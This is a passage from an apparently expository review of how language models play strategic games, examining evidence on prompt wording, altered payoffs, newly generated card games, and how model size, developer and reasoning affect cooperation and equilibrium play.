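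The table gives stronger evidence that wording affects GPT-4o mini than that it doesn't affect Claude Haiku. If choices within a game have a correlation of 0.5, as in the earlier example of ten-round games, GPT-4o mini's rise is still more than four standard errors. On the same assumption, the 95 per cent margin for a change in Haiku's rate is about 32 points either way, and it would be about 14 even if the choices were independent. Haiku may well react to wording less than GPT-4o mini does, but ten games per version are too few to show that it doesn't react at all. Its bluffing rates in round 10 were 22, 40 and 70 per cent across the versions, each based on nine or ten choices. These differences may be due to chance, or the wording may have changed how Haiku's play developed during the game without changing its average rate.

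Repeating a prompt doesn't show how a model behaves under other wordings, so researchers have to vary the wording. Wording also affects comparisons with people. In the inspection game of Sohail and colleagues, human players earned points, but the prompt promised the models cents to give them an incentive to do well.

### Altered payoffs and names

To avoid games that models may have memorised, *GameBench* (2024) uses nine games with no published strategy guides or dedicated online forums. A more direct approach is to change a famous game so that the textbook answer no longer applies.

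Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this with a 16-round prisoner's dilemma and a 24-round game of rock-paper-scissors. They tested models from 2024 and 2025, all of which have stronger successors. In the prisoner's dilemma, players earned 4 points each if both cooperated and 2 each if both defected, while a lone defector got 6 and the cooperator 1. The altered version swapped the 4 and the 6, so that mutual cooperation earned 6 each and a lone defector got 4. These are the payoffs of a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only by cooperating but either can catch a hare alone. Defection was no longer dominant, because the best response to a cooperator was to cooperate. In other versions, the researchers renamed the actions "stag" and "hare", with either the old payoffs or the new ones.

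Two of the published tables seem to have been swapped. The table for new names with the old payoffs shows both copies of a model scoring 96 points, although 16 rounds of mutual cooperation would earn each only 64. In the table for new names with the new payoffs, the highest score is 64, although 96 should be possible. The table below corrects for this apparent swap. For each game, it averages nine pairings between copies of the same model under three prompting styles, with five matches per pairing.

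| | Old payoffs, old names | Old payoffs, new names | New payoffs, old names | New payoffs, new names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.0 | 64.0 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 64.0 | 95.0 | 96.0 |
| Mistral Large | 61.6 | 53.4 | 67.8 | 88.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 36.7 | 34.6 | 71.7 | 77.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 33.8 | 33.8 | 41.6 | 38.1 |
| *Constant cooperation or stag* | 64 | 64 | 96 | 96 |
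| *Constant defection or hare* | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |

Georgousis and colleagues take the scores of 96 as evidence that the strongest models respond to changed incentives. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores don't support this. The model cooperated in every round of both games, and its total rose because the same moves earned more points. Claude Sonnet 4 gives better evidence, despite its lower scores, because it mostly defected under the old payoffs and often cooperated under the new ones.

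Mistral Large comes closest to the pattern that recall would produce. It earned 96 per cent of the cooperative total in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma and 92 per cent in the ordinary stag hunt, but only 84 and 71 per cent when the names of one game went with the payoffs of the other. Changing both the names and the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma produces the standard stag hunt, which models may know well. The result depends on the corrected table headings and on noisy scores, so it is worth following up but is not yet a finding.

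DeepSeek R1's low scores are harder to interpret. Mutual hare hunting is also an equilibrium, so a pair that stays there has not necessarily misread the payoffs. Georgousis and colleagues describe hare as the safer choice when the partner is unpredictable. Hare does have the better worst case, but a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to hunt stag or hare expects 3.5 points from stag and 3 from hare. DeepSeek R1 either assumed a lower chance of stag or did not calculate expected payoffs. The study also lists a limit of 50 output tokens, which would leave very little room for the step-by-step reasoning that one prompt requested.

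In rock-paper-scissors, the researchers tripled the stake when paper meets rock. If players choose rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$, the three actions earn the same when

$$s-3p=3r-s=p-r=0,$$

which gives one-fifth rock, one-fifth paper and three-fifths scissors. The action with no part in the tripled prize becomes the most common, because it beats the paper that the prize attracts. Georgousis and colleagues looked instead for a shift towards the actions with higher rewards, and by that test a model that moved to paper would seem to have adapted better than one that found the equilibrium.

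They report that many models stayed close to equal shares and scored near zero. The scores don't show which strategy the models used, because one player's gain is the other's loss and two copies that play alike will average zero with any strategy. The models may have stayed close to equal shares because they recalled the usual solution, found the new one too hard to work out, or worked it out but could not produce the right mixture.

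### Newly generated games

In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) used a program to generate the games. The program combines decks, betting rounds, auctions, hidden roles and other parts into two-player card games, and writes a rulebook for each. In one game, each player gets three cards from a deck of eight. Players may peek at an opposing card between betting rounds, with a 50 per cent risk of losing a chip, and each king in a player's final hand subtracts 3 points. Of 12,351 random designs, 2,000 passed automatic checks for balance and playability, and the researchers picked 50 that differed as much as possible from one another.

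Twelve models played 40,412 matches of one deal each. The matches were paired, with the seats exchanged, so that both models faced the same conditions. The program replaced any reply it could not read with a random legal move, which affected at most 0.33 per cent of any model's moves. GPT-6 Astra, a September 2026 model that OpenAI has since replaced, had the highest average, but its lead over the next three models was within the margin of error.

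The researchers could solve 27 of the new games exactly, and had models play against the solutions. The five strongest models broke even, losing an average of 0.004 chips per deal, with an interval from a loss of 0.24 to a gain of 0.28. The three weakest lost 0.88. Since the games were new, the strong models cannot have recalled the answers. Playing against a perfect opponent is a more informative test of this than playing against other models, because all the models may play a new game equally badly.

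A model can break even without playing the equilibrium, though. Against an opponent who mixes actions in the equilibrium proportions, a player loses nothing by always picking one of the actions that should be mixed. The strongest models almost always gave the same answer to the same situation. An opponent who knew this could exploit them, but only for about 0.06 chips per deal. The solved games also exclude most of the hardest games.

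New games can introduce new errors. Later checks found that 12 rulebooks misstated when a player pays a hidden cost, and that the game program had a serious bug. Rerunning the games with corrected rules and software changed no model's rank by more than one place.

### Recall or greater difficulty

A model that does well on a famous game and badly on an altered one may have relied on memory, but the altered game may also be harder. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move one-third of the time is an easier solution to find than the altered game's split of one-fifth, one-fifth and three-fifths, even for a player who has never heard of the original. The beauty contest with a multiplier of 4/3 may also be harder than the familiar version, since people do badly at it too.

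*GENSTRAT* offers some evidence that difficulty matters more, at least for card games. Shadarevian and colleagues used simulations to measure each game's complexity, without using the language models' results. The gap between the strongest and weakest models was 1.8 chips per game where the best action depended little on later play, and 5.0 where it depended on later play most. By contrast, a game's distance from two textbook versions of poker did not predict how closely the models' ranking in that game matched their overall ranking. But if unfamiliar rules hurt all the models equally, the ranking would stay the same. General knowledge of poker could also still help in every game. The researchers say that new games rule out memorised solutions but not the transfer of strategic knowledge, which they want to measure.

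Guided reasoning can help to distinguish recall from difficulty. *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models* (2023) tested models that had been shown worked examples of how to search through the possible outcomes and assign values to them. The models then handled new payoffs in seven types of game, though less reliably when the examples left out parts of the procedure. If a current model fails an altered game but solves it with such guidance, it could do the calculation but did not do it unprompted, possibly because it relied on recall. If it fails even with the guidance, difficulty is the more likely explanation.

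A cleaner test keeps the mathematics, and therefore the difficulty, fixed and changes only how familiar the game looks. A researcher could give a model the rock-paper-scissors game with the tripled stake twice, once with the usual names and once with the letters J, Q and Z, which Sohail and colleagues used because models have biases towards the ordinary names. If the model plays the moves in the right proportions with the letters but equally often with the names, the names must have triggered the familiar answer. If it fails on both, that would suggest that the game is too hard for it or that it has trouble choosing at random.

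Repeated play can hide or reveal a model's reliance on a memorised strategy. A model that starts with one sees its results and may correct itself after a few rounds, so a total over 16 or 24 rounds mixes the first mistake with the recovery. The first round comes before any feedback and shows how the model responds to the rules alone. If researchers report that round separately, over enough runs, they can see both the model's initial answer and whether experience changes it. *GENSTRAT* uses single deals, so it cannot show the effect of experience. Models' results improved by 0.72 chips per game when they were told a programmed opponent's exact strategy, but no model could discover that strategy by playing the same opponent again.

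## Comparing models of different sizes

A language model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Larger models usually know more and calculate better, and researchers often ask whether they also reason better about strategy. The answer depends on whether researchers measure how close a model's play is to equilibrium, how much it earns against given opponents, how closely it resembles human play, or how well it adjusts over the rounds.

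### Four sizes of Qwen3

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve open models on games with published human results. Four of them, from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, played with their optional reasoning switched off. Copies of each model played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a ten-round public goods game and the one-shot money request game. The last row shows how far, on average, the model's requests would have to move to match the human ones, as a share of the range from 11 to 20.

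| | 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, cooperation (%) | 0 | 100 | 85 | 95 | 20–50 |
| Public goods, first contribution (%) | 100 | 100 | 50 | 15 | 50 |
| Public goods, last contribution (%) | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 15 |
| Money request game, distance from people | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.06 | – |

The 4B model always defects in the prisoner's dilemma. Constant defection is an equilibrium, so this model scores perfectly on equilibrium play, followed by the 14B, 32B and 8B models. Ranking them by points earned reverses this order, and neither ranking follows model size. Two copies of the 8B model earn 3 points each per round, compared with at least 2.9 for the 32B model, 2.7 to 2.85 for the 14B model, and 1 for the 4B model.

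In the public goods game, the larger models come closer to the equilibrium, which is to contribute nothing. The 4B model contributed everything, even though it always defected in the prisoner's dilemma, where the incentive is of the same kind. Its defection there looked perfectly rational, but it is unlikely to have come from working out the payoffs.

The ranking of models by similarity to people also changes from game to game. In the money request game, the 32B model is closest to people and the 4B model is farthest away. In the prisoner's dilemma, no model falls within the human range, but the 4B model is closer to it than the 32B model (20 percentage points away, compared with 45). Similarity also depends on when it is measured. Of the eleven models with enough data, eight matched people's first contribution to within ten points and none matched the last, so a one-shot test would have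 made these models look far more human than a repeated one.

Small changes to the prompt would reorder the models again. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order of the two actions, the 14B model's cooperation fell by 58 points, from well above the human range to inside it. Telling the 8B model to reason step by step cut its cooperation by 99 points.

### Payoffs against shared opponents

When models are compared by their payoffs, the result depends on who the opponents are. Take ten-round matches with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A player who always defects earns 50 points against a program that always cooperates, 14 against grim trigger and 10 against a program that always defects, for a total of 74. A player who always cooperates earns 30, 30 and 0, for a total of 60. Without the program that always cooperates, the cooperative player leads by 30 to 24.

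Mammadli and colleagues tested ten models against nearly the same opponents. The models ranged from 3 to 70 billion parameters and came from four families (Granite, Mistral, Llama and Qwen). Across the five games, the correlation between size and payoff was 0.37. It was highest in Cournot competition, at 0.66, and much lower in Colonel Blotto (0.24) and the stag hunt (0.12).

With ten models, a correlation of 0.37 has a 95 per cent interval from about −0.34 to 0.81, so the data are compatible with a strong link or none. Using 300 runs per matchup does not narrow this interval, because there are still only ten models.

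The result also depends on how one counts parameters. The 35B Qwen model is a mixture of experts, so it uses only some of its parameters, about 3 billion, for each token. The correlation between the logarithm of model size and the average published score over the five games is 0.32 if the Qwen model counts as 35B and −0.07 if it counts as 3B.

The clearest success for a small model came in the Vickrey auction, a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Granite 3B had the best average score, 74.3 out of 100. Its lead over Llama 70B, which scored 73.8, is within the margin of error, but it clearly beat Mistral 24B, Granite 30B and Qwen 35B. Granite 3B reliably bid what the item was worth to it, which is a dominant strategy in this auction and doesn't require predicting rivals' bids. The result shows that a small model can follow a good rule consistently,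 but not that it can reason deeply about other players.

Comparisons within model families are also mixed. The larger Llama and Qwen models each beat their smaller versions in four of the five games. But Granite 3B scored higher than Granite 30B in all five, by only 0.2 points in two of them. In the game of chicken, where daring is the better move only if the other player swerves, Granite 8B dared 96 per cent of the time, while the 3B and 30B versions never did.

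Mammadli and colleagues suggest that size matters most in Cournot competition because finding the equilibrium there takes more reasoning. The mix of model families could also explain the pattern. The Llama and Qwen models produced aggressively, while most Granite and Mistral models held back, and high output earns more when rivals limit theirs. Llama 8B scored 40.4 in this game, ahead of Mistral 24B at 35.2 and Granite 30B at 13.2. If the largest model belongs to a family that tends to produce aggressively, that tendency can look like an effect of size.

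### Developer, tier and generation

Affonso argues that a model's developer explains more of the variation in cooperation than its size, reasoning ability or generation. Across 25 models, cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Measures of coordination and strategic depth varied much less.

There is little evidence for the comparison between developer and size. The supporting table gives averages by developer but does not include size, and most of the commercial developers do not publish parameter counts. The cooperation rates for individual models allow a rough check. Grouping the 25 models by their seven developers accounts for about 40 per cent of the variance in these rates, but seven random groups of the same sizes would account for 25 per cent on average. Separating the nine frontier models from the sixteen mostly cheaper ones, which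 is a crude proxy for size, accounts for 36 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for a random split. The proxy therefore accounts for almost as much of the variance with two groups as developer does with seven.

Even this split does not isolate the effect of size, because the frontier models never played against other language models. Anthropic's two Haiku models cooperated about 40 per cent of the time and its four larger models about 70 per cent. Affonso takes this as a sign that cooperation rises with capability, but the Haiku models were also the only Anthropic models that played against other language models, many of which rarely cooperated.

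The shifts between generations are easier to interpret where the models faced the same mix of opponents. Google's Flash models cooperated in 8.3 per cent of their choices in version 2.0, 28.5 per cent in version 2.5 and 56.8 per cent in version 3. OpenAI's small models became less cooperative. Affonso reports a drop from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano. That comparison mixes two size tiers, but cooperation also fell within each tier, from 50.3 to 38.5 to 6.3 per cent for successive mini models and from 15.1 to 1.5 per cent for the nano models.

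These changes are as large as any difference between sizes in the study, and they go in opposite directions for the two companies' models. A researcher who compares a small model from one generation with a large one from the next could therefore find that larger models cooperate more or less, depending on the developer. Neither finding would show which model reasons better, since a model can cooperate or defect because of a preference or habit rather than strategic reasoning.

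### Adjustment over rounds

An iterated beauty contest tests more directly whether larger models follow what their opponents do. Vignesh Natarajkumar, Takayuki Ito and Rafik Hadfi ran one with the 1.5B, 3B, 7B and 14B versions of Qwen 2.5 and describe it in the workshop proceedings *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026). In each of five rounds, four players chose a number from 0 to 200, and the player closest to half the average won a point. Each experiment had ten trials.

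When four copies of one model played together, the guesses of the 1.5B and 3B models stayed in a narrow range and did not approach the equilibrium of 0. The 7B and 14B models started with lower guesses and reduced them from round to round. A prompt that asked for step-by-step thinking sped up this decline but did not help the two smaller models. By this measure, the larger models adjust better, although a model that always chose half of the last average would also show a steady decline.

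In the second experiment, models of all four sizes played in one group. Before choosing a number, each model predicted the next average, described what every player wanted and predicted every player's number. The table shows the predicted averages, with the average error in the last row.

| Round | True average | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 106 | 150 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
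| 2 | 70 | 100 | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 38.75 | 100 | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| 4 | 26.5 | 38.75 | 35 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 19.25 | 26.5 | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Average error | – | 31.0 | 14.3 | 22.3 | 19.3 |

Natarajkumar and colleagues conclude that larger models track the true average more accurately. Their figures do not support this, because the 3B model has the smallest error. From round 2 on, predicting the previous round's average would have given an error of 21.7, and only the 3B model did better. The 1.5B model predicted the previous round's average in the last two rounds, and the 7B and 14B models did so in round 3. All the true averages are multiples of a quarter, as the average of four whole numbers must be, so the table probably shows a single trial, and another trial could give different results.

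The better evidence for an effect of size is how the models used their predictions. The 7B and 14B models chose numbers that fitted their stated intentions. The 1.5B model often picked a number above the average it had just predicted, although the target was half of that average. Its main problem was choosing a sensible response rather than forming a belief, which a researcher could not have determined from its guesses alone.

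The small models also played better in the mixed group than among copies of themselves. Natarajkumar and colleagues suggest that the small models may have been imitating the stronger players' numbers instead of modelling their thinking. But the two experiments also used different prompts, and only the mixed group had to write out predictions for every player.

### What else changes with size

Numerical precision can matter more than size. Researchers often quantise a model, which means storing its parameters with fewer bits to save memory. In the one-shot beauty contest of *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, the 3B version of Qwen 2.5 guessed 0.91 on average with 4-bit parameters, 44.5 with 8-bit and 39.2 with 16-bit. The 4-bit average would make it the deepest reasoner in the family, while the 8-bit average lies between levels 0 and 1.

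The guess of 0.91 could also come from misreading the prompt, which told the model to aim for 0.6667 times the average and allowed decimals. A model that repeated the multiplier as its answer would seem to be almost at equilibrium. Checking the raw replies would show whether this happened. Po Han Teo, the study's author, found no average effect of precision in the public goods game and treats it as a minor setting, but precision could still have a large effect on one model size in another game.

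The anomaly also affects the study's case that reasoning depth rises with size. At three of the five temperatures, guesses fell steadily as models grew, except for the 3B and 32B models. Teo reports a p-value of 0.042 for this trend. This matches 1/24, the probability that four models would fall in that order by chance, so the test covers only the four models that fit the pattern. Leaving out the two exceptions after seeing the results makes the p-value too low.

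Training data and methods differ between model families and between generations of the same family, and these differences can outweigh size. In Shadarevian and colleagues' newly generated card games, Gemma 4 31B scored about 2.6 chips per game more than Llama 3.3 70B, a model more than twice its size but from an older generation. Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, can also outweigh size. In Teo's experiments, it changed the models' first-round contributions more than any other setting, while size had no clear effect.

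Reasoning before answering is probably the most important of these differences. Bin Tareaf tested it with the ultimatum game, in which one player offers a share of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. Usually a rejection leaves both with nothing, but in this version the responder received 40 points for rejecting, so it should have rejected every offer below 40. A 7B model trained to reason rejected those offers more than 95 per cent of the time and accepted offers of 40 and above. Qwen3 32B, with its reasoning switched off, accepted offers of 33 and 37, and Qwen3 8B accepted everything.

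*The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds a difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models. As games became more complex, non-reasoning models played the equilibrium less often (correlations of −0.40 to −0.42), much as people did (−0.44). The correlation was only −0.18 for GPT-OSS, a reasoning model, but GPT-OSS played the equilibrium at close to the maximum rate, which left less room for variation.

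The effect of reasoning also depends on what is measured. Affonso ran Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without extended thinking. Thinking raised their scores for strategic depth but changed their cooperation rates by no more than two percentage points.

Reasoning models also need enough tokens to finish their replies, as Kimi K2 Thinking's lost replies showed. Giving every model the same token limit therefore doesn't by itself make a comparison fair, and researchers should check how many answers were lost at each model size.

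The sizes of commercial models are usually unknown, so any plot of them by size relies on guesses. Names such as Mini, Flash and Haiku indicate a model's tier within one company's range at one time. In the card games, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the older Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.63 chips above the average model.

Self-play also makes models of different sizes harder to compare, because changing the model changes its opponent too. In self-play, the 8B version of Qwen3 earned three times as much as the 4B version. But if the two played each other and made the same choices as in self-play, the 4B model would earn 5 points per round and the 8B model none. The same caution applies to the bubbles that Saxena and colleagues linked to middling capability.

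### A fair comparison

A fair test of size would use at least five sizes from one family and generation, all with the same tuning and numerical precision. Five sizes can be ranked in 120 ways, compared with 24 for four, so a ranking that perfectly matched size would be much stronger evidence. Researchers should run every size with reasoning on and with it off, if the models support both. Repeating the test on a second family would show whether the pattern holds beyond the first.

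The beauty contest suits this purpose because it works as a one-shot and as a repeated game. Suppose the tested model plays against three programs, the target is two-thirds of the average, and the programs' numbers average $m$. The model's best guess $x$ solves

$$x=\frac23\cdot\frac{3m+x}{4},$$

which gives $x=0.6m$. If the programs average 50, the best guess is 30.

The same guesses provide all four measures. Their distance from 0 shows how close the model is to equilibrium, and their distance from $0.6m$ shows how well it responds to these opponents. Comparing them with the spread of human guesses shows how closely the model resembles people, provided the people faced the same programs. Over several rounds, the change in the distance from $0.6m$ shows whether the model adjusts. The programs should lower their numbers for a few rounds and then raise them, to distinguish a model that adjusts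 from one that simply lowers its guess every round.

Researchers would also need a one-shot version whose prompt announces a single round, because the first round of a repeated game is not quite the same as a one-shot game. Models of each size should play enough complete runs for researchers to detect the difference they are studying. Existing studies have done parts of this.

| | Most sizes in one family | Same opponents for every size | Game format | Independent runs per condition |
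|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammadli and colleagues | 3 | Nearly | One-shot | 300 |
| Bin Tareaf | 4 | No, self-play | Both, in different games | 30 in repeated games |
| Teo | 6 | No, self-play | Both, in different games | 24 groups in the repeated game |
| Natarajkumar and colleagues | 4 | Only in the mixed group | Repeated | 10 |
| Affonso | Sizes mostly undisclosed | Fixed programs, plus other models for 16 of the 25 | Mostly repeated | 1 or 5 |

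Tewolde and colleagues ran one-shot and repeated versions of the same games, but their six models do not form a series of sizes. Jia and colleagues tested 22 models, but only in one-shot games. None of these studies tested a series of model sizes against the same opponents in both versions of one game.

The strongest models of late 2026 are mostly untested in repeated games. In September, Shadarevian and colleagues added GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash to their card games, where the three scored 0.72, 0.45 and 0.63 chips per game above the average model. A larger thinking budget improved results in all four model families in which they varied it, but the improvement was clear in only one. These scores come from single deals, so they cannot show whether the newest models adjust better over repeated rounds.
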